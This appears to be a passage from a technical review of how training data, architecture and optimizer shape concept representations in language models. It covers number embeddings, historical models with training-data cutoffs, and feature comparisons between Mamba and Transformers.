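### Why a spike is not enough

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike of any size is compatible with a probe that barely beats guessing. Let e(n) be the embedding of n, for N numbers starting at 0, and define

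F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

Φ_T = ‖F_{1/T}‖² + ‖F_{2/T}‖² + … + ‖F_{(T−1)/T}‖²

F_ν measures the wave with frequency ν, and Φ_T is the total power of the waves that repeat every T numbers. We can sort the numbers into classes by their remainder after division by T and take the mean embedding of each class. If T divides N, Φ_T equals N times the average squared distance between the class means and the overall mean. The spike therefore depends only on how far apart the class means are, not on how widely each class scatters around its mean.

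An example with nine numbers is enough to show the consequence. With T = 3, we can write each number as n = r + 3m, where r is the remainder after dividing by 3, and place it on a line at e(n) = r + Bm.

| Remainder | Numbers | Positions with B = 0.1 | Positions with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 2.1, 2.2 | 2, 3, 4 |

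The class means are 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1 when B = 0.1, and 1, 2 and 3 when B = 1. Neighboring means are 1 apart in both cases, so Φ₃ is 9 × ⅔ = 6 for both. Cutting the line at 0.6 and 1.6 separates the classes perfectly when B = 0.1, but the classes overlap when B = 1. For example, the numbers 2, 4 and 6 have three different remainders but share the position 2, so no probe can separate them. A probe can classify at most five of the nine numbers correctly when B = 1, compared with three by guessing.

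With more numbers, the limit on a linear probe's accuracy gets closer to chance. For 1,000 numbers and T = 10, a large enough B limits every linear probe to 10.9% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and leaves the spike unchanged.

Conversely, perfect separation requires some power at period T. A linear probe divides the space into convex regions, so if each class lies in its own region, its mean does too, and the means must differ. Fu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that no linear probe beats chance when Φ_T is zero, but their proof supports this only for probes that rely on differences between class means. The claim fails in general. If the number 0 is placed at −1, 2 at 1, and both 1 and 3 at 0, the even and odd numbers have the same mean, but a cut at 0.5 still classifies three of the four correctly.

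### Changing what the model can learn from the text

To find out what the remainder classes depend on, Fu and colleagues retrained the Transformer under altered conditions:

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only 1 number visible | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
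| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | near 0 |

To isolate numbers from each other, the researchers divided each passage into segments and blocked attention between them, without changing the text. With one number per segment, the model can learn about 50 only from the words around it. This roughly halves κ at T = 10, but κ for the distinction between odd and even falls only from 96 to 86. Segmenting also shortens the context of each number, so some of the loss may come from having fewer surrounding words rather than from isolating the numbers.

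With a window of two tokens, the model can use only one preceding token to predict the next. κ is still well above chance, so immediate neighbours already carry a good deal of information about remainders, and longer windows add more.

Swapping breaks the link between numbers and words by replacing the numbers in a passage with numbers from another part of the corpus, in their original order, while leaving every word in place. Lists such as 1, 2, 3 survive, but 24 no longer tends to appear near "hours". The resulting κ of 29 is lower than with windows of only two tokens, so the association between numbers and words matters a great deal.

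In the last condition, the researchers independently replaced each number with a random one, keeping every number as common as before. The surrounding words and other numbers then gave no information about which number appeared, and the probe's accuracy fell to chance. But the spectrum barely changed in this or any other condition. The frequencies of individual numbers are therefore enough to produce the spikes, while the remainder classes depend on co-occurrence, the kind of statistic from which Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months.

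Simple co-occurrence counts don't fully explain how models represent numbers, though. Fu and colleagues also fitted word2vec and PPMI, a method based on counts of word pairs, to the same 10 billion tokens. At T = 10, κ was 29 for word2vec and 27 for PPMI, compared with 45 for the Transformer that never saw two numbers together. A trained network can evidently extract structure from text that these embedding methods miss, which limits how well a theory of embeddings can predict what the network learns.

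The researchers then trained two of these Transformers further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The one pretrained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. The remainder classes may have helped, but the second model had also missed everything else that text conveys about numbers, such as the contexts they typically appear in, so the comparison can't show how much the classes contributed.

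### Changing the network and the optimizer

Much of the LSTM's failure came from its lack of residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Both steps of a Transformer layer have them. When Fu and colleagues added them to the 12-layer LSTM, κ rose from chance to 85 at T = 2 and 39 at T = 10. The score at T = 10 is still below the Transformer's, but the recurrent design was not the main obstacle to learning odd and even.

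The mathematics suggests how the connections help. In a real embedding, each class scatters by different amounts in different directions. Let λ_min and λ_max be the smallest and largest variances of this scatter. A linear probe works well if it can find a direction in which the variance between the classes is large relative to the variance within them. The best ratio available lies between

Φ_T / (N(T − 1)λ_max) and Φ_T / (Nλ_min).

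If λ_max is far larger than λ_min, the same spike can occur with good or very poor separation. In the LSTM, λ_max was 8,569 times λ_min, and adding residual connections reduced this to 1,048 times. Without residual connections, the LSTM's best ratio at T = 10 was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

The networks were not fully matched. Outside the embeddings, the LSTM had 101 million weights, while the other three had 185 to 189 million. It also had no normalization layers and was the only one trained with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Fu and colleagues rule out a lack of capacity because a 4-layer LSTM did neither better nor worse than the 12-layer one, but a smaller network's failure is weak evidence about a larger one. The improvement from residual connections is more convincing evidence because they added no weights.

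Fu and colleagues compared two optimizers as well. AdamW scales the update of each weight separately. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and adjusts the update so that it is equally strong in all the directions it covers. These are the values of κ at T = 10:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The Transformer is the best of the three with Muon, and Mamba-2 is the best with AdamW. A researcher who used only one optimizer would draw the wrong general conclusion about which architecture learns remainders best. The difference between optimizers is about three points for Mamba-2, which might disappear in repeated runs, but the Transformer's difference of 13 points is harder to dismiss. Even in the Muon runs, the researchers trained the embeddings with AdamW at the same learning rate, so most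 of Muon's effect on them probably came through the rest of the network.

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives independent evidence that the optimizer affects what a network represents. Ruan and colleagues trained Transformers of 124 and 354 million weights on web text, with the same architecture, data and training budget for each optimizer. The Muon-trained models handled corrupted text better, adapted better to new tasks, and had activations spread more evenly over many directions. They found the same advantages in image networks, but they didn't test a design like Mamba-2, the one case where Fu and colleagues found AdamW ahead.

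Different properties of a model's number representations thus have different causes. The spikes depend on how often each number appears in the text, and hardly at all on the network or optimizer. The remainder classes depend on both what appears near each number in the text and how the network is connected, and the optimizer also matters.

### Learning remainders from addition

A model can also learn remainder classes without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained Transformers from scratch on addition problems alone, using two random seeds for each optimizer. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits, and the tokenizer split them into three-digit chunks. In 734,512 + 481,903 = 1,216,415, the last chunks of the two numbers give 512 + 903 = 1,415, so the model has to write 415 and carry 1. The first chunks and the carry give 734 + 481 + 1 = 1,216, so it writes 216 and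 carries 1 again.

Each chunk of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000, which determines the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. These models used the same vectors to read tokens and to score possible outputs, so the need to predict these remainders directly shaped the embeddings. Both optimizers produced sharp spikes and a nearly perfect κ for 2, 5 and 10.

In the other version, all numbers and sums stayed below 1,000, so each was a single token and no sum wrapped around. The probe stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the seed. With AdamW, one run suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. This helps explain the earlier result of Zhou and colleagues, whose model developed no spikes when trained only on addition. Their sums went up to 520, the last number before GPT-2-XL's tokenizer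 starts splitting some numbers into several tokens.

The two versions differ in more than their tokens. The short one has only about 500,000 distinct problems, and the model trained on each roughly a thousand times. In a closer comparison, Fu and colleagues used six-digit addition throughout and changed the tokenizer. Three-digit chunks again produced spikes and remainder classes, but a tokenizer that made most numbers single tokens produced neither. The second tokenizer needs far more distinct number tokens, so each appears less often in training, which may have contributed to the failure.

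The numeral system matters too. Training on six-digit addition in base 10 produced classes for 2, 5 and 10, and base 15 produced them for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the probes stayed at chance. The wrap-around argument can't explain this by itself. Any chunk of base-16 digits wraps at a power of 16, which preserves whether a number is odd or even, so the model should have learned at least that distinction. Fu and colleagues suggest that the base must also split into factors with no common divisor other than 1, as 10 splits into 2 and 5 and 15 into 3 and 5. A problem in base 10 then breaks into two smaller, independent ones. The only prime factor of 16 is 2, so it can't be split this way. The explanation fits all three bases, but three is a small sample.

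Tokenizers for ordinary text vary in how they divide numbers. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits 1337 into 133 and 7, while others separate every digit. With GPT-4's method, the chunks of two numbers don't always line up by place value, so the simple rule for carrying no longer works. *TokSuite* is a set of 14 models, each with about a billion weights outside the embeddings, that share the same architecture, starting weights and sources of text but use different tokenizers. The models differ in how well they handle misspellings and unusual formatting. Altıntaş and colleagues tested the models' answers rather than their internal concepts.

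Their design also shows how hard it is to change only the tokenizer. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 100 gigabytes of text with the byte-level tokenizer and 471 gigabytes with Gemma 2's. If every model had trained on the same text instead, some would have trained for many more steps than others.

### Larger models and later layers

The controlled runs used small models and mostly examined their embeddings. Fu and colleagues applied the same probe to eight released models with between 124 million and 671 billion weights. At T = 2, 5 and 10, κ was above 98 in all of them. GPT-2, the smallest, scored 99.9 at T = 10 with fewer than half as many weights as the controlled Transformer, so the Transformer's score of 85 can't be due to its size. At T = 7, seven models were at or near chance, and DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84. In decimal notation, the last digit of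 a number is its remainder when divided by 10, while the remainder for 7 depends on all the digits, and perhaps only a much larger or longer-trained model learns it.

Released models have much more in common than spikes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that the same 63 frequencies are strongest in the number embeddings of models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. How often numbers appear in text could explain this match, but probably can't alone explain the results of the paper's probe, which combines waves to recover a number's exact value. Fitted to activations from ordinary sentences, the probe usually exceeded 90% accuracy on numbers left out of the fitting. In the smallest Llama, a probe fitted to one layer also worked on most other layers.

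At least one model, OLMo 2 32B, is an exception. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) found little sign of the wave pattern in its embeddings, and the paper's wave-based probe did poorly on them. Yet the model gets only 0.05% of additions wrong. It may represent numbers in some other form, or build the waves in later layers. In Llama 3 1B, where the pattern is strong, the same probe misread the embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999. Moving these four embeddings into line with the pattern reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6% to 13.0%, so the pattern affects that model's arithmetic, at least slightly.

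Embeddings can't contain the answer to a sum, so the model has to compute it in its layers. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) follows the last digit of the answer through the layers of one model as it adds and subtracts. At layer 34 the ten possible digits are barely separated. They begin to form a circle at layer 35, and the circle is clear by layer 38. None of the controlled runs show whether the text, the network or the optimizer causes structure that appears this late.

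The same waves also play a part in concepts other than numbers. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for several periods to Llama-3.1-8B's activations during ordinary addition. The directions they found overlap substantially with the part of the activations that holds the answer to questions about months and other cyclic concepts. The directions for period 100 overlap only with the part that holds the answer to addition questions, the one task whose answers can exceed 100. Whatever gives a model its number representation may therefore also influence how it calculates with months. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays can also have clear spikes without separate classes.

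## Removing a concept from the training text

Fu and colleagues scrambled the numbers in their training text without removing them. Other researchers have left a concept out of the text entirely and checked whether the model develops it anyway.

A model trained only on text from before the telephone lacks the word "telephone" and facts about telephones, such as that Bell patented one in 1876. Whether the model lacks the concept is less clear, because passages about telegraphs, speaking tubes and the human voice may supply most of what the concept requires. Researchers could test this by describing the device in the prompt and checking whether the model can tell telephones from other devices in new examples.

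A word can appear in a text without its later meaning. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched Polish text from 1800 to 1918 for signs of later material and found "Stalin" as an ordinary surname in the press of 1914. A filter that deletes words can therefore remove text unrelated to the concept. It can also miss passages that describe the concept in other words.

### Removing a sentence pattern

English speakers occasionally say "a beautiful five days", with a singular article before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed sentences with this construction from a training text of about 100 million words and trained Transformers on the rest. The models still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it, such as "a five beautiful days". They did worse when related phrases, such as "a few days", were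 also removed, which suggests that the models had generalized from those phrases.

In *Filtered Corpus Training*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to many grammatical patterns, using both LSTMs and Transformers. The Transformers were better at predicting text, but the two architectures did about equally well on the patterns missing from their training.

These experiments remove a pattern but leave its words in place. Similarly, the circle of months survived the deletion of month co-occurrences because other parts of the text carried the same information. Both studies compare the probabilities that models give to sentences, so they show that a pattern affects the output but not how the model represents it.

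### Removing a subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material relevant to biological weapons. Even the strictest filter removed less than a tenth of the documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed material, with no measurable loss on unrelated tasks. The missing knowledge was also hard to add through further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, and far harder to add than it was to restore in models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed.

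The filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so they must have had enough of the surrounding concepts to understand the passages. This is unsurprising, since the training text still contained most of general biology. The experiment shows that removing text can keep a model from learning facts, but not that the models lacked the concepts those facts are about.

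### Removing everything after a date

Training a historical language model only on text up to a chosen year removes later words, facts and possibly concepts all at once. Instructing a modern model to ignore later events is a poor substitute because it doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

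Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM mostly on books from Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford used a much larger collection that also included newspapers, patents and case law (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Grigorian and Yaghoobian used mainly British texts (*TimeCapsule*, 2026), and Liu used classical Chinese texts (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026). A group of economic historians made Ranke-4B, a family of models with several cutoff dates.

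| Model | Weights | Text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters | 1840 |
| TimeCapsule | 1.2 billion | 16 billion words | 1875 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946 |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest) | 349 million | 3.1 billion words | 1918 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |

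A common test of the cutoff uses surprisal, which measures how improbable a model finds a text. For a text to which the model gives probability p,

bits per byte = −log₂ p / (length of the text in bytes).

Luo and colleagues collected 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and gave each model a description of each event and its year. The base version of TypewriterLM had an average surprisal of 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed no such rise across the same period. On nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, Talkie's surprisal similarly rose after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

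Descriptions of later events also contain later words, so this test mixes missing facts with missing vocabulary. Kocur isolated the effect of vocabulary by putting words from before and after the cutoff into matching sentences. The largest Polish model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte to encode the later words, or about 25 more bits for an eight-letter word. It would therefore assign a later word of that length a probability roughly 30 million times lower than an earlier one. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. This is strong evidence that the words are missing, but a model could assign a word a low probability and still represent the thing it names.

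### A controlled change of cutoff

Historical and modern models differ in much more than the cutoff date of their training text. Liu compared two more closely matched Transformers, each with 294 million weights and the same architecture, tokenizer and training schedule. One was trained on the text selected for the 1840 cutoff, and the other on the same text plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, an increase of 2.7%.

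The test text was a year-by-year history of the Qing dynasty, compiled between 1914 and 1927. Because some passages are harder to predict than others, Liu divided each model's surprisal by that of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. Liu then divided the result for events after 1840 by the result for events up to 1820. A ratio of 1 means that, relative to Qwen, later events are no harder for the model to predict than earlier ones.

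The value was 1.33 for the model trained on the earlier text and 1.16 for the model trained on the extended text, so a small amount of added text removed about half of the excess over 1. The two models' surprisal stayed within 2% of each other in every decade from the 1360s to the 1810s. In the 1820s, where the added records begin, the first model's surprisal was 7% higher than the second's, and from the 1840s on it was 10 to 20% higher. When Liu trained the first model again, the two runs differed by at most 3% in any decade, so chance is unlikely to explain these gaps.

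The comparison also shows that a surprisal curve is a poor guide to a model's cutoff year, because the test measures how much the training text overlaps with the sources of the test text. For the full Lüshi-1840 model, the surprisal of events rises from the 1820s because the court records in its corpus end in 1820. The corpus has hardly any official records from the next two decades, although books from those years were allowed.

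Another test asked models to pick from four options a historical person's courtesy name, a second name that educated Chinese men took as adults. Lüshi-1840 was right for 82% of people who died before 1800 but only 35% of those born in 1840 or later, where guessing would give 25%. Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 73% to 66%. Adding the later records to the smaller model didn't improve its score on the later group, because court records seldom give courtesy names.

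### Recalling events

Luo and colleagues also asked models to explain an event and give its year. They kept 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could answer, and also used it to judge the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard did not require the year.

| Model | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, relaxed | Later events, strict | Later events, relaxed |
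|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, post-trained | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, instruction-tuned | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, instruction-tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-1900 is another English model, with 3.3 billion weights, trained on text up to 1900. A model that recalls few events from the text it was meant to learn will also recall few from leaked text, so TimeCapsule's perfect score on later events is almost no evidence that its cutoff held.

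A model's failure to answer is also weak evidence that a fact is missing. The model talkie met the strict standard for only 2.9% of earlier events before post-training and 34.5% after it. Most of this rise probably came from learning to answer questions, since talkie's pretraining text had already covered the period.

### What they write about later inventions

Grigorian and Yaghoobian prompted TimeCapsule with three terms whose modern meanings arose after 1875. For "computer", it generated "the right lung is enlarged and hypertrophied infiltrated with pus". For "internet", it generated text about the sea and its great enemy, and for "airplane", text about something useless in the open air and an air pump. They interpret such outputs as Victorian analogies. In their account, "computer" leads to calculation, then to statistics of births and deaths, then to lung disease.

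The experiment doesn't test that chain. A small model will continue almost any prompt with fluent text, and TimeCapsule couldn't correctly explain and date a single event from its own period. Invented words would have been a useful control. If "florputer" also produced text about a diseased lung, the association with calculation wouldn't be needed to explain the result.

They also report that concepts are arranged differently in TimeCapsule and in BERT, an older model trained on modern text. "Progress" lies near "dominion", "conquest" and "empire" in TimeCapsule, but near "improvement", "invention" and "machine" in BERT. TimeCapsule's associations are what one might expect from nineteenth-century books. BERT also has a different architecture, tokenizer and training objective, so the training text is only one of several possible causes of the difference.

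A more informative prompt among Liu's examples uses "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese term for a train. Lüshi-1840 continued with "so named because it has the force of fire". An earlier version, whose training text mistakenly included much later material, continued with "what is now called a train". The newer model could use the parts of the term to explain the name, but its response didn't connect the term with rails, steam or passengers. Liu chose this example from fourteen prompts as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often either response occurs.

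A single answer can mislead us about whether a model has a concept, even one that was common in the period its training text covers. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what "matches" means, it described the act of matching or adjusting things and did not mention the matches that light fires. Its training text runs to 1913, long after those matches became common. The model may well represent both senses and have produced only one.

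### Forming a later concept from the prompt

Levine and colleagues came closest to testing whether a historical model can learn something new from a description. They trained pairs of models with the same architecture, one on text from before 1931 and the other on modern web pages. They showed the models a few programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem.

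The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code, but they improved slowly as they got larger. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and Talkie had to write the decoding function. It copied the encoding function and changed a plus sign to a minus.

The researchers suggest that this reflects an understanding of inverse functions. If so, the model applied an old concept in an unfamiliar notation, since people were shifting letters and undoing the shift long before 1930. Every correct answer from the historical models was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. These results provide no evidence that the models formed a general concept of a program, and the test evaluates only the finished code, not the activations.

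Researchers could better test for a missing concept by describing a later invention without naming it, then asking about cases the description doesn't cover. For example, they could describe a telephone and ask whether two people who speak different languages could use it to negotiate. They could repeat the test with an equally unfamiliar but impossible device, to check that the model was following the description. A linear probe could then show whether the model's activations separate telephones from telegraphs in new sentences.

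### Leaked text

These experiments depend on the training text containing nothing from after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues found that TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913, could answer when Czechoslovakia was founded (1918). They traced the answer to a serial publication on mineral resources. The catalogue dated the whole series to 1882, when it began, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. An earlier version of the model had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 in the same way, from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

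Talkie, a 13-billion-weight model, has similar leaks. Levine and colleagues report that it has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can enter the training text through new introductions and footnotes in old books.

A simple filter can fail badly. The one Liu used for the first corpus assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines, so it placed the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model the Qing reign names up to 1840, its most probable next character was the first character of the next emperor's reign name. After Liu rebuilt the corpus, that character fell to 203rd place. A further check found at least four books that were probably too late, and one medical work with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests on the model would not have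 detected this material.

Stricter filtering can also remove documents that belong in the training text. Kocur found a canal act of 1911 with cost estimates from 1923 onwards, and a loan from 1908 with repayments until 1968. A rule that rejected every document mentioning a later year would delete these texts, along with others in which people of the time wrote about the future.

### Modern ideas in post-training

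Clean pretraining text isn't enough if the model then learns to converse from modern examples. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used DPO, with a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging which answers were better. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those on popular websites. The final stage used conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

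Luo and colleagues restricted the answers to old vocabulary, a method they call lexically grounded instruction tuning. Every word in an example answer must occur in a particular passage from before 1913 or belong to a short list of grammatical words such as "the" and "this". If the passage doesn't contain the word "railway", the answer can't use it either. A program rejects answers that break the rule, after allowing for different word forms and scanning errors.

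The questions were harder to keep free of modern influence. Claude Opus wrote them for the first 1,000 answers, and people checked them for knowledge from after 1913. The researchers then trained the 1913 model on these examples to write questions itself, and a modern model chose which of the resulting question-and-answer pairs to keep, almost 288,000 in all.

This method blocks later words, but old words can express later ideas, such as a demand for equal pay. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that values from after 1913 could remain in the model undetected. The restriction also seems to make the model perform worse. In a direct comparison, the better of two tuned versions won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which has fewer than half as many weights and learned from unrestricted modern answers.

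### Less text and worse text

A model trained on historical text may fail to show a concept because the model is weak. There is much less old text than web text, and most of it comes from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same amount of computation, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning of the machine transcriptions raised this to 70%.

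Comparing talkie with its modern twin, which has the same architecture and amount of computation, helps show whether talkie's errors come from weakness or from ignorance of later events. Talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. It did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and arithmetic. The remaining gap in knowledge can't be due to architecture, but it could be due to the quality of the transcriptions or the subjects that old books cover.

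The language of a test also affects a model's score. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. On scenes without modern topics, TypewriterLM scored 36.2% and GPT-2 XL 48.2%. When Luo and colleagues had a selection of these scenes rewritten in older prose, TypewriterLM rose to 40.0% and GPT-2 XL fell to 41.2%. Most of the apparent difference in common sense therefore came from how familiar each model was with the style of the text.

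Style can also favour a historical model. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, and talkie's base version did best when models were scored on the probabilities they assigned to authentic answers. Modern models did badly on some of the longer answers because they assigned higher probabilities to present-day wording. When the models wrote their own answers, talkie scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, and Kimi K3, a large modern model, scored 94.4.

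### How often a concept must occur

Even when a concept isn't removed from the training text, it may be too rare for a model to represent it well. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. They tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's representation of each country into that of its capital, such as "France" into "Paris". In GPT-J and OLMo-7B, which have 6 to 7 billion weights, such a map reliably existed once the paired names had appeared together in the training text an average of about one to two thousand times.

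The threshold applies to a simple linear map shared across a relation's pairs, and some rarer relations had such maps too. A model may also store individual facts about rarer pairs in a less regular way. The result is a correlation across relations, and frequent relations may be easier to learn for reasons other than their frequency.

Liu's faulty corpus gives a lower figure for a single fact. The model predicted the start of the reign name Xianfeng although the name occurred at most 869 times in 1.58 billion tokens. These occurrences had much less effect on Liu's other tests, which required knowledge of many separate events and people.

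No single number of examples is the minimum for learning every concept, because models also learn from indirect evidence, which counts of a word or phrase leave out. Misra and Mahowald's models learned something about the construction in "a beautiful five days" from almost no examples of it. When the training text included examples, the models learned the construction better if the adjectives, numbers and nouns varied, so a model may learn more from a few hundred different examples than from the same few repeated.

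## Matched comparisons of different architectures

Researchers can study the effect of architecture by training two kinds of network on the same text. Fu and colleagues did this for numbers, and traced much of the LSTM's failure to its lack of residual connections. Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare thousands of features at once, but introduce mismatches of their own.

### How each network remembers earlier text

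A Transformer's attention step stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every token it has processed. For each new token, it computes a query, compares that query with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best. The store grows with the text, and the network can take information directly from any earlier token.

A state-space model such as Mamba has a memory of fixed size, called the state. In simplified form, each layer updates its state h at token i by

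h_i = a_i h_{i−1} + b_i,

where a_i determines how much of the old state remains and b_i is the new information. If a_i is 0.9 at every step, only 0.5% of an item remains after 50 tokens. If it is 0.99, about 60% remains. Mamba computes a_i and b_i from the current token and the few before it, so it can hold on to some items longer than others, but it can't keep everything.

This difference shouldn't matter much for months, because the word "March" gives a model most of what it needs to represent the month. It is more likely to matter for distinctions that depend on exact details far back in the text, such as which of two people signed a contract first. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) notes that Mamba often does poorly at retrieving information from long texts.

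### Matching features between Mamba and a Transformer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) made what they believe was the first comparison of Mamba and Transformer features using sparse autoencoders. They compared Pythia-160M, an open Transformer from the research group EleutherAI, with a Mamba model that had 130 million weights. Both models used the same tokenizer, had vectors with 768 entries, and were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of text. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the output of each layer, 12 in Pythia and 24 in Mamba.

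They then ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded how active each feature was at each token. For every Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the feature with the highest Pearson correlation with it. The correlation is 1 if the two features' activity rises and falls in perfect proportion, and 0 if there is no linear relationship.

An imperfect match could come from the architecture, or from the random seed of the model or the autoencoder. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained with another seed, and in a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia.

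| What the Pythia features were matched with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| New autoencoders for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

When only the autoencoder was retrained, the features' best correlations averaged 0.81. Changing the model's seed as well lowered the average to 0.76, and changing the architecture from Pythia to Mamba lowered it only slightly further, to 0.74. For over 60% of the features, the best correlation in Mamba was nearly the same as in a second Pythia trained with a different seed.

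The gap of 0.02 may be an underestimate. Mamba has twice as many layers, so each Pythia feature had about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba, compared with 295,000 in the second Pythia. The best match from a larger set tends to be closer, even if the extra candidates are no more similar on average.

Features also varied widely around this average. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a counterpart in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95, but most of the closest matches were simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark. More complex features usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8, and their counterparts often shared a theme but responded most strongly to different examples. Most features below 0.2 had no recognisable meaning. A high average is therefore better evidence that the models share features for commas and word endings than that they share a concept like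 anger.

Matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's sixth layer usually matched one around Mamba's twelfth. But simple features took up a larger share of Mamba's layers, and its first seven layers mostly matched Pythia's first three. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with RWKV, another recurrent design, and found slightly lower correlations, which they suggest may be due to how the autoencoders were trained.

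These results are good evidence that two quite different architectures represent many of the same distinctions when they learn from the same text. They don't show that the features are arranged in the same way.

### How the two networks copy a repeated phrase

Wang and colleagues also compared how the models use information from earlier text. If a passage contains "Mrs Abernathy smiled" and later "Mrs", a good prediction for the next token is "Abernathy". (This example treats each word as one token.) Transformers often make this prediction with an induction circuit, which works in two steps. One attention component copies information about "Mrs" to the position of "Abernathy". When "Mrs" occurs again, a second component finds that position and retrieves "Abernathy".

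To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers used random sequences with a repeated token. They replaced parts of the model's activations with those from a sequence in which a different token followed the repeated token's first occurrence. Replacing the state at layer 17 lowered the correct token's logit by 8 to 10. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 8 divides the token's odds by about 3,000. Replacing the state at any other layer lowered the logit by no more than about 2.

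Mamba therefore performs the same kind of lookup with different parts. A convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it, combines "Mrs" and "Abernathy", and the state stores the pair until "Mrs" appears again. But Mamba writes the pair into its state one token late, at "smiled", which Wang and colleagues call an "off-by-one" difference. They saw the same delay when the model had to work out which of two people received an object. The design doesn't require the delay, because the convolution could already combine the two words at "Abernathy". The researchers don't know why the delay develops.

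### Two conflicting percentages

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much Mamba and Transformers have in common. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti et al., 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Transformer's, while Mohan et al. (2026) report that only 5% of features are transferable between the architectures.

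Nagaraj and colleagues compared one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one middle layer of Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active at a token, and scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity:

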